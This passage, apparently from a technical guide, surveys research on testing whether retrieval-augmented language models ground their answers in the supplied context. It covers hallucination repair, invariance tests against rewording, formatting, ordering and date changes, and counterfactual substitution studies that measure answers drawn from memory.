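Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this trade-off on RAGTruth. A detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test responses as containing errors. The researchers split these into 7,926 claims and asked a language model, the *verifier*, whether the source supported each one. They then tried three repairs for the claims that failed: deletion, replacement with text from the source, and rewriting. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system fell back on a simpler repair, with deletion as the last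 resort.

Three judges from different model families assessed the results:

| Repair | Text kept | Responses with errors, according to Qwen | According to Llama | According to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion scored best with every judge but kept the least text. The amount of text kept doesn't measure quality either. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the source that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supports the new sentence, but the sentence doesn't address the ambience.

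Much of the deleted text was probably fine. The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims to RAGTruth's human annotations. The verifier flagged 2,584 of these, but only 1,035 overlapped with an error that annotators had marked, for a precision of 0.401. It flagged 85.8% of the claims with marked errors.

Deleting all the flagged claims would still raise the share of matched claims free of marked errors from 82.6% to 96.1%, but it would also discard 27% of the sound claims. The share of sound claims rises whenever errors are more common among the deleted claims than among all claims, even if most of the deleted claims are sound.

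Of the 916 responses, 176 had no errors according to the annotators, but the system still edited 83.5% of them. The detector had wrongly flagged all 176. It left another 1,581 clean responses alone, so the system edited only about 8% of all clean responses in the test set. Some of the 176 may also contain errors that the annotators missed, since each judge found errors in at least 74% of them before any repair.

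A scoring formula can cause the same inflation. Kamelhar removed contradicted claims from the denominator when scoring 1,000 examples from a fact-checking dataset. The average groundedness score rose by 0.058 with each of three judges, although the answers had not changed.

A groundedness score therefore needs a measure of completeness beside it. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) scores the two separately and defines completeness as including all the critical information from the context. For a factual question like Dana's, a better test is whether the reply answers the question. Cheng and colleagues use an eligibility check to combine the two requirements in a single FACTS Grounding score. Separate scores are more useful for diagnosis, because a combined score doesn't show whether a model invents claims or avoids the question.

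### How well the remedies work

Evaluators often use judges from several model families, partly because models may favour their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own model's responses 3.23% higher on average. But a model's responses might legitimately fit its own judging standards better. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving the same answers to GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers only 0.5 percentage points less often than the other judges did, which could easily be chance.

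Combining judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. On FaithJudge's summaries, a majority vote of three models had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 84.0% for the best single judge. Voting helped on some other tasks, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as trusting their own knowledge over the reference. In the repair study, all three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates of how much deletion helped ranged from 4 to 39 percentage points. Agreement between model families is therefore better evidence for a ranking than for an error rate.

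Human-labelled examples in the prompt have helped more. FaithJudge's labelled examples, nine per article, raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on the same summaries to 84.0%, from a best of 68.8% without them. With these examples, o3-mini still passed most of the benign additions. General examples may not be enough. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues added examples to GPT-4o's prompt, its accuracy drop on science questions with random replacements stayed at about 49 points. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop to 34 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.

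Another remedy is to calibrate the checker by using labelled examples from the domain where it will be used to choose a better threshold. The gains in the repair study would have been modest. Lowering the verifier's threshold for accepting a claim from 0.5 to 0.1 would have raised its precision from 0.401 to 0.464 but cut the share of errors caught from 85.8% to 78.9%.

Labelled examples can also correct a reported error rate. Let $q$ be the share of claims that the checker flags, $r$ the share of unsupported claims it catches, and $f$ the share of supported claims it wrongly flags. The estimated share of unsupported claims is

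$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

The verifier flagged 37.3% of the matched claims, with $r = 0.858$ and $f = 0.271$. The formula gives 17.4%, the same share that annotators had marked. The two shares have to match here because $r$ and $f$ come from the same claims. On new data, the correction works only if the checker makes mistakes at similar rates, which is why the examples should come from the target domain. Even within RAGTruth, the verifier's median support probability was 0.97 for claims in summaries and 0.56 for claims in answers to questions. Mulakkayala and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each task but did not test them.

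Minimally edited pairs can show whether a checker is using a shortcut. For example, an evaluator can have the checker test "Dana gets 20 days" against the original handbook and against a version in which her hire year is 2018. The claim shares the same words with both versions, so a checker that looked only at the claim or at word overlap would give the same verdict twice and get one wrong. Dana is also fictional, so the checker can't know the answer from training.

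Selvam and Ghosh used a similar method on a larger scale. They changed one fact in a set of passages, turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into a 35% rise, for example, and had models answer from the altered text. The judges then compared the answers with the original passages, and caught the false value in 84.6% of answers that had adopted it but only 66.7% of answers that gave both values. These rates may overstate how well the judges check answers against the passages, because a judge that already knew the true figure could spot the false one without reading the passage.

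Training on such pairs can remove a shortcut, but perhaps only for the kinds of sentence it covers. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. They also tested it on a separate set of sentences comparing two things. In cases where word overlap was misleading, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Leaving some sentence types out of the extra training could also create a new error. BERT originally accepted all the valid inferences from passive sentences, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". After extra training in which the only passive examples were invalid inferences, it rejected all the valid ones.

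## Does the answer stay the same when nothing relevant in the context changes?

We can use edited handbooks to test the model that writes the answers as well as the checker. If the model relies on the information in the handbook, then rewording the text, saving it as a web page or adding a paragraph about parking shouldn't change its answer about how much leave Dana gets. If one of these edits changes the answer, something irrelevant was influencing it. These are called *invariance tests*.

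### Rewording the context

*Evaluating LLMs (Part 2)* proposes an invariance test for retrieved text. Jung borrowed the idea from contrastive learning, a method of training image models. Software makes altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and training pushes the model to represent all the copies similarly, so it learns to ignore the differences between them.

In Jung's test, rewordings of the context take the place of the altered pictures. The evaluator first records $p(y \mid x, c_0)$, the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers $y$ for the question $x$ and the original context $c_0$. A language model then rewords the context in several ways. Each rewording $c_t$ should use different vocabulary but preserve the causal information, the part from which a reasonable answer follows. The evaluator asks the question again with each rewording and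 adds up the differences over the set of rewordings $T$:

$$D = \sum_{t \in T} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x, c_0)\;\|\;p(y \mid x, c_t)\,\big]$$

Jung takes a low total as a sign that the answer is grounded.

KL divergence is the measure that MIRAGE uses to compare a model's probabilities with and without documents: $\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it gets large when $q$ gives little probability to answers that are likely under $p$. Suppose that "20" and "25" are the only possible answers about Dana's leave. (These numbers are invented.)

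| Version of the handbook | Probability of "20" | Probability of "25" | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Rewording A | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Rewording B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.794 |

The calculation for rewording B is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.7} = 0.989 - 0.195 = 0.794$$

The direction of the comparison matters. With rewording B as $p$ and the original as $q$, the divergence is 1.03.

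Jung prefers KL divergence to cross-entropy because cross-entropy also rises when the model is unsure of its answer given the original context. If $H(p,q)$ is the cross-entropy and $H(p)$ is that uncertainty, then $\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = H(p,q) - H(p)$. Jung's post has a plus sign where the minus should be, which would count the uncertainty twice.

A real model can phrase an answer in too many ways to compute the sum over all of them, but an evaluator could estimate it from samples. The post also suggests a simpler measure, the probability of the original answer under each rewording. For the answer "20", this probability is 0.88 with rewording A and 0.30 with rewording B.

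Jung justifies the test with four cases:

| Case | Context contains the causal information | Rewordings preserve it | Original answer is grounded | Expected divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes or no | High |
| 4 | No | Nothing to preserve | No | High |

An evaluator should rule out Cases 3 and 4 in advance, so that the score separates Case 1 from Case 2. The post reports no experiment, so this argument is the only support for the test.

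### What a stable answer leaves open

The argument fails in Case 2 because it assumes that an ungrounded answer depends on particular words in the context, which the rewordings remove. An answer from parametric memory doesn't depend on the context, so rewording the context doesn't change the answer and the divergence is low. The same happens in Case 4. If someone asks whether New Year's Day is a public holiday, the model will answer yes however the handbook phrases its leave rules.

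Suppose the reworded handbook is: "Anyone who joined before 2020 gets 25 days off. Anyone who joined in 2020 or later gets 20 days off. Dana joined in 2022." A model will still answer 20 whether it applies the rule, recalls a common allowance of 20 days or copies the figure nearest to Dana's name. If the order of the two rules is swapped, only the copying model changes its answer, to 25. The model that recalls 20 will be correct after any edit that keeps the right answer at 20, so detecting it requires an edit that changes the right answer.

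A low divergence is therefore never enough to show that an answer is grounded, and a grounded answer can also have a high divergence. If a rewording changes "20" to "twenty", a grounded model may copy the new spelling, and its probability of writing "20" will drop sharply even though its answer means the same thing. The evaluator has to group answers by meaning before comparing them.

High divergence is also ambiguous, because the rewording may have lost something. "Newer staff get 20 days off" sounds like the original rule but no longer says who counts as newer. Jung expects few such failures and hopes to average them out. He also suggests giving each rewording a weight:

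$$w_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x, c_t)\;\|\;p(y \mid x, c_0)\,\big]$$

The weights are meant to discount rewordings that lost the causal information, but the formula appears to do the opposite. It is the original comparison in reverse, so a rewording gets more weight the more it changes the output. Suppose nine rewordings behave like A, and one behaves like B because it dropped the hiring cutoff. The plain average divergence is 0.08, almost all of it from the faulty rewording, while the weighted average is 0.78.

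Reversing the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because it would discount both faulty rewordings and good ones that had revealed a real dependence on wording. You can't tell from the model's output which kind of rewording caused a change, so someone has to compare the original and reworded texts.

### Thirteen kinds of change

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, built this comparison into their test. Their framework, SURE, alters retrieved passages in 13 ways, which fall into five types:

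| Type | Changes |
|---|---|
| Style | Simpler language; more complex and formal language |
| Source | Paraphrase by another language model; paraphrase by the model under test |
| Logic | Sentences in random order; in reverse order; in an order that a language model chose |
| Format | JSON; HTML; YAML; Markdown |
| Metadata | A timestamp; a link to the data source |

They took 1,000 questions from NQ-open, a set of real Google searches, and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each, which gave them 100,000 question-passage pairs. After altering a passage, they kept the pair only if a language model judged that the original and the new version entailed each other. This filter should remove "Newer staff get 20 days off", because the handbook entails that sentence, at least on a loose reading, but the sentence doesn't entail the handbook's rule. They then used a text search to check that any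 correct answer in the original passage was still there word for word.

The filter kept about 79,000 of the 100,000 pairs for changes of style, about 84,000 for paraphrases, and almost 99,000 for changes of format. It probably rejected some acceptable versions, since its entailment judgments are sometimes wrong. Still, a loss of 16% to 21% suggests that rewordings fail too often for an evaluator to rely on averaging.

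SURE then compares the model's answers before and after each change. The *robustness rate* is the share of pairs where the answer was correct both times or wrong both times. The *lose rate* is the share that went from correct to wrong, and the *win rate* is the share that went from wrong to correct. Accuracy changes only by the difference between the last two:

$$\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = \text{win rate} - \text{lose rate}$$

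These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. They cover questions that the model could answer from memory, with passages that contained the answer:

| Change | Lose rate | Win rate | Robustness rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | 7.8 | 9.2 | 83.0 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 5.9 | 7.7 | 86.4 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| Reverse sentence order | 5.1 | 4.1 | 90.8 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
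| HTML | 11.9 | 3.7 | 84.5 | 63.9 | 55.8 |
| Markdown | 2.3 | 5.5 | 92.2 | 63.9 | 67.0 |
| Timestamp before the model's training cutoff | 2.1 | 2.1 | 95.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Simpler language changed the correctness of 17% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. Adding a timestamp did not change accuracy, although about one in 24 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy alone doesn't show nearly all of these changes, because the answers that became right offset those that became wrong.

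Llama's average robustness rate was 84% for changes in style, 86% for source, 89% for format, 93% for sentence order and 95% for metadata. The types ranked in the same order for Mistral-7B, the other model in the main experiment, with rates from 86% to 94%.

Format had the clearest effect on accuracy. The eight-point drop from HTML is consistent with *PIXELRAG* (2026), which found that models did worse with raw HTML than with plain text on nearly every benchmark and attributes this to the number of tags. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) compared JSON with Markdown on questions that combine several facts, and found that Markdown raised the F1 score by 0.086 in one setting. Some of what looks like poor retrieval or poor reading may therefore come from the file format.

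However, a high robustness rate can mean very little. When the passage lacked the answer and the models couldn't answer from memory, the rate was about 99% for every kind of change, because the answers counted as wrong both before and after the change. The prompt told the models to reply "NO-RES" when the passage didn't contain the answer, but the scoring treats that reply as wrong too. The 99% therefore includes both correct "NO-RES" replies and wrong answers.

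When the passage contained the answer, robustness was about the same whether or not the model could also answer from memory. Memory may have mattered less than usual here because the prompt told the models to extract the answer from the passage.

Yang and colleagues also tested larger models on a hard subset of pairs where both small models had switched between right and wrong answers. On this subset, GPT-4o's robustness rate was only 89% when the passage carried a Twitter link. The subset is useful for comparing models, but its rates don't show how often such changes happen in ordinary use. Reasoning didn't help either. DeepSeek-V3 had a robustness rate of 96.5% for style, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, had 84.5%.

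Training on altered passages did help. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the correct answer for both versions of a passage, then tested it on web pages from a different search engine. Robustness rose for all five types of alteration, for example from 87.5% to 94.5% for style. But this training rewards consistently correct answers, which a model could also learn to give from memory.

### Why some irrelevant changes help

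In SURE, simpler sentences can turn wrong answers into right ones, possibly because they make the answer easier to find. Markdown can too, and this may be because it adds little clutter. But meaningless text can also have this effect.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before benchmark questions. Each model answered every question 20 times with the strings and 20 times without. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of correct answers to question $i$. The change in accuracy is the average of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions. The researchers also calculated *instability*, which ignores the direction of each change:

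$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If one question goes from 90% correct to 50% and another goes from 50% to 90%, accuracy stays the same but instability is 40%. They report the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions as well. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the results in percentage points were:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
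|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

A model that samples its answers will sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling the answers without the strings, and subtracted it from the last two columns. SURE makes no such correction. Its models ran with little randomness, but some of its wins and losses may still be due to chance. An evaluator can check this by running the unaltered prompt several times.

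Answers tended to change more when the model was unsure, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether they would get better or worse. This makes sense if irrelevant text slightly shifts the probabilities, because a small shift can favour either of two almost equally likely answers. A change from wrong to right is then as much a failure of invariance as the reverse, because the model had no better reason for its new answer.

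The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so an evaluator can't use one model to find the fragile questions for another.

These questions came without documents, so the experiment shows how irrelevant text disturbs recall and reasoning. Answers might be steadier with a clear passage. GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points when it reasoned step by step, but reasoning made things worse on SURE's hard subset. The tasks and models differ too much to tell which result is more typical of retrieval.

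### Order and repetition

In older models, the position of a passage could strongly affect accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the passage with the answer moved to the middle of the prompt. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, placing the passage in five positions among 20 documents and using 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's models were even less sensitive.

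A two-point gap is small, and some of it could be chance. But these figures are averages over all questions, so they could hide changes in individual answers, as accuracy did in SURE. The other 19 documents were also random documents from the same dataset, which are probably easier to ignore than real search results.

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual questions with the top five search results. Five passages have 120 possible orders, and the answers of small Llama and Qwen models varied substantially across them, even though the prompts were under 1,000 tokens long. The answers also varied when the passage containing the correct one always came first, so the order of the other passages matters too.

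Repeating a source shouldn't change the answer either. If an outdated handbook is on five pages of a company's website and the current one is on a single page, the five copies are still one source. Naphade (2026) studied repetition in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* using GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 documents from Google searches.

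For a random subset of 200 questions, models first answered without documents. They then received up to ten documents that argued for the opposite answer. In one condition the documents were distinct, while in the other they were all paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often each model switched its answer:

| Model | Distinct documents (%) | Paraphrases of one document (%) |
|---|---|---|
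| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

Naphade compares this to the *illusory truth effect*, the human tendency to believe statements more after hearing them repeatedly. But when the prompt held only one or two documents, distinct documents changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer more often than paraphrases did. Paraphrases changed it more often only as the prompt grew.

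Repetition may not explain the whole difference. The questions have fewer than five documents per side on average, so the distinct condition may often have run out of documents before reaching ten. The paraphrases were also written by a language model, while the distinct documents were raw web text. In SURE, paraphrasing a passage with a language model raised accuracy slightly, so the cleaner writing may have made the paraphrases more persuasive. A better control would paraphrase every distinct document too.

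The documents also had no web addresses or dates. A person who got ten unlabelled texts making the same argument might reasonably take them for ten sources, at least if the wording varied enough.

The effect was weaker, and switches were less common, when the prompt already contained one document on each side. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents now kept more of their influence than paraphrases, though paraphrases could still be stronger in some smaller models. Document order again had a small effect, with Llama-3.1-70B 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document that agreed with it came first.

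### Irrelevant passages

Search results often include passages that are on topic but don't help. For Dana's question, a page about parental leave is probably more distracting than one about parking. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) grouped irrelevant texts by their similarity to the question and found that accuracy fell as similarity increased. Models also wrote longer reasoning, apparently because they were checking whether the texts were useful.

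*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) surrounded a passage containing the answer with two kinds of irrelevant passages, random Wikipedia text and on-topic search results that lacked the answer, and varied the mix. Accuracy didn't fall in proportion to the share of on-topic search results, so a test that uses only one mix could be misleading about accuracy with other mixes.

An irrelevant sentence can also distract a model when it is inside the right passage. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about causes in short texts. When the text stated the cause, most errors came from irrelevant details elsewhere in it. The sentence about 25 days could mislead a model answering Dana's question in the same way, since it is true but has no bearing on her leave.

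Adding irrelevant passages is a useful invariance test, as long as they really are irrelevant. For example, if the question is about the standard leave allowance and an added page about parental leave mentions that this allowance has changed, the answer should change too.

### When is a date relevant?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the question. Yang and colleagues treat timestamps as spurious because the answers to most of their questions don't change, but they note that a timestamp can be causal information for a time-sensitive question. If Dana's company has two handbooks with different allowances, their dates are a good reason to prefer the newer one. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* found that dates improved answers to questions about facts that change over time and slightly lowered scores where time was irrelevant.

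Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether models use dates properly. They collected 50 official recommendations or rules that a later decision had replaced. The models saw the same old document twice, once with a date when it still applied and once with a date after its replacement. The right answer was different each time, so giving the same answer both times was an error.

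Changing only the date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table.

Ahmed and colleagues see the small effect of dates alone as a failure. It is a failure for a user who needs current advice, but less clearly a failure of groundedness, because an old document and a later date don't imply that the rule has changed. A model would need outside knowledge to change its answer. Once the prompt includes the rule's end date, the new answer follows from the context, and a grounded model should give it.

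Some dates in the context have no bearing on the answer, even when the question is about time. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, separated the date a page was revised from the date it was downloaded. In one example, an August 2024 version of a Wikipedia page lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a July 2025 version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on 16 July 2025. The prompt includes both versions with their revision dates, so the answer is Boston regardless of when the pages were downloaded.

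The researchers gave two versions of each page different download dates, 16 July and 17 July, then swapped the dates. The swap shouldn't affect the answer, because downloading an old page doesn't update it. But across 595 pages, five open-weight models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In most cases where a model lost the correct answer, it gave the outdated one instead. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to choose by download date.

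GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were far more stable, losing at most 2.3 points on the same 128 pages. Memory doesn't seem to explain this, since they lost at most 2.5 points on the questions that each had got wrong without documents. Oh and colleagues also tested 128 invented records, which no model could have memorised. The five open-weight models lost more than 90 points on these, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at high reasoning effort, answered every question correctly whichever version had the matching date.

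## Does the answer change when a relevant fact in the context changes?

An answer from memory can pass every invariance test, so detecting one requires an edit that changes the correct answer. The standard method, *counterfactual substitution*, replaces a fact in the context with a false one and checks which version appears in the model's answer.

### Swapping the answer

The basic procedure has four steps:

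1. Find a value, such as a name or a year, that appears in both the answer and the context.
2. Replace it everywhere in the context with a false value of the same kind.
3. Ask the same question again.
4. Label the answer by the value it gives. The false value almost certainly came from the context. The original value is no longer there, so the model must have supplied it from memory. An answer that gives neither value, or both, gets no label.

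Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed this test for models that answer questions from a retrieved passage. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, for example, their software changes "Germany" to "Taiwan". A model that still answers "Germany" when asked whom the US fought has ignored the passage. The software picks each replacement at random from other answers of the same type, so a place replaces a place and a date replaces a date. People who read a sample of the edited passages picked out the expected answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals.

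The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of edited passages for which it still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share for which it gives the substitute, the *memorization ratio* is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times, its ratio is 20 / (20 + 60), or 0.25. The ratio leaves out the answers that match neither, and there can be many of them. A version of T5 trained on Google searches rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. When one passage was edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird". In a sample of 40 answers that matched neither value, nearly half were made up and appeared nowhere in the passage.

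The ratio also depends on what the model learned in training. In one experiment it was 29.5% for questions in T5's training data, but 1.5% for questions whose answers had not appeared in that data. The second ratio may be lower because the model had no memorized answers to give, rather than because it relied more on the passages. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that low ratios can include questions whose original answer the model never learned.

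When Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages to T5's training data, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unedited news questions rose by 4.4 points. Training on poorly retrieved passages had the opposite effect, presumably because the model learned that its passages were often useless. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained to read several passages at once seldom answered from memory, with ratios below 3.6% on one question set and 8.5% on another.

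### More convincing fakes

Replacing a name everywhere can produce strange text. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) used this method to build 99,094 examples for training and testing. To change the birthplace of the actor David Soul, their software replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar". The passage then placed his birth in Amritsar, Illinois, and mentioned a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. A model might disregard such a passage because the text is incoherent, even if the model learned nothing about David Soul in training.

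Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, had a language model write new paragraphs instead. Their dataset, Fakepedia, starts from facts that the older model GPT2-XL could recall, and each paragraph describes a false version of one of them, such as an Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model under test then chooses between the true answer and the one in the paragraph, so guessing would score 50%. In a harder variant, the paragraph implies the false answer in two steps instead of suggesting it directly. The table shows how often models chose the paragraph's answer, with and without an instruction to rely only on the text:

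| Model | Direct, with instruction (%) | Direct, without (%) | Two steps, with instruction (%) | Two steps, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 90 | 60 | 49 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84 | 70 | 82 | 58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 90 | 73 | 71 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 50 | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 1 | 50 | 5 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the most capable model in the table, almost always chose the true answer unless told to use only the text. Without that instruction, this is hard to call a mistake, since the question asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and it is in Paris. With the instruction, choosing Paris 72% of the time is a clear failure to follow the context. (Monea and colleagues also studied the models' internal activity on these paragraphs.)

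The effect of model size varies between studies. Longpre and colleagues found that T5's memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on questions like those it had trained on. But in Fakepedia, the two larger Llama 2 models followed the text far more often than the smallest one.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on short false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often, but this varied a lot between model families. Part of the trend arises because several small models couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement, so they had no correct answer to remember.

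The wording of the question also mattered. In the most extreme case, a Qwen model's rate of remembered answers changed by 95 percentage points when the prompt was a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is", instead of a plain question. Replacing the one-line statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. Tests with single false sentences may therefore overestimate how often models would reject a normal retrieved document.

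FaithEval, a benchmark from 2024, tests models on false contexts and two other kinds of flawed context. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing toolkit that includes it, FaithEval has 4,992 question-context pairs. Some contexts don't contain the answer, and the model should reply "unknown" or something similar. Others contain documents that disagree, and the model should report the conflict. The rest contradict common knowledge, and the model should answer from the context anyway. *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews hallucination benchmarks, reports that models had particular trouble with this last kind and often reverted to common knowledge.

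### How often cited claims come from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied the method to answers with citations. They gave each model 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages per question. Then they changed a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and asked again. By default, they shifted years by 18 to 40 years.

When they changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that it came out on "June 29, 1967". That answer is false but came from the context. When they changed the founding year of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two of the edited passages. Here are the results for all six models:

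| Model | Claims from memory (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 0.6–2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 4.5–9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 6.1–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 6.0–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 10.4–16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 12.6–19.4 |

The rate rises with model size within the Qwen family, though the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B has nearly twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B.

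These rates depend on how far the edit moves the value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved a year by 2 to 5, 8.2% at the default distance, and 16.3% at 120 to 200. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates at the same distances were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the test partly measures how implausible the false value is, and that "resistance to contradicting evidence" would be a better name for the result. They think the smallest edits come closest to measuring where answers come from.

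Adding four worked examples of cited answers to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten had no detectable effect.

The rates also leave out many answers. Between 19% and 24% of the records gave neither value clearly enough to label. The method also needs a number to edit, and while about 70% of answers in the main question set contained one, only 16.5% did in a set that asks for long explanations. A model might rely on memory much more or much less when it writes an explanation without dates or figures.

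The labels also allowed the researchers to compare ways of detecting remembered claims without editing anything, but none was accurate enough to act on.

### Copies that the edit misses

Abbas and colleagues' first results were about twice as high because the software had edited the passages but not their titles. In a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", for example, it changed the year in the text to 2029 but left the title alone. A model could have read "2016" in the title, but the test would count that answer as coming from memory.

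People found the problem by labelling 97 answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels differed from the automatic ones in 18 cases, 15 of them because the original value was still visible in a title or in the question. Depending on the model and dataset, this was true of 31% to 95% of the answers first labelled as memory. The corrected method also edits titles and drops any case where the value appears in the question. This lowered the share of answers labelled as memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of questions with lists of answers, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

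The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22% because the method had the same flaw on every dataset. Their similarity therefore wasn't good evidence that the method worked, although the researchers first took it for a stable result.

Other substitution datasets may contain similar leaks. Ju and colleagues print an example about which country uses the rufiyaa. The expected answer after the edit is Sri Lanka, but the printed passage still names the Maldives. This may be only a misprint, but if the dataset contains such cases, a model that reads the passage correctly would be marked wrong. Their quality check found no original names remaining in 200 edited examples, but all 200 came from their other source dataset.

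Automatic replacement can also change too much unless the software recognises whole values. For example, replacing every "20" in Dana's handbook with "22" would change both the cutoff year and her hire year to 2222.

### Answers that object to the edit

Some answers fit neither label. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date of the last season of the reality show *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that year with citations but added that the dates "seem unusually high" and could be an error. In other cases, the model gave the edited value, stated the true one from memory, and objected to the source.

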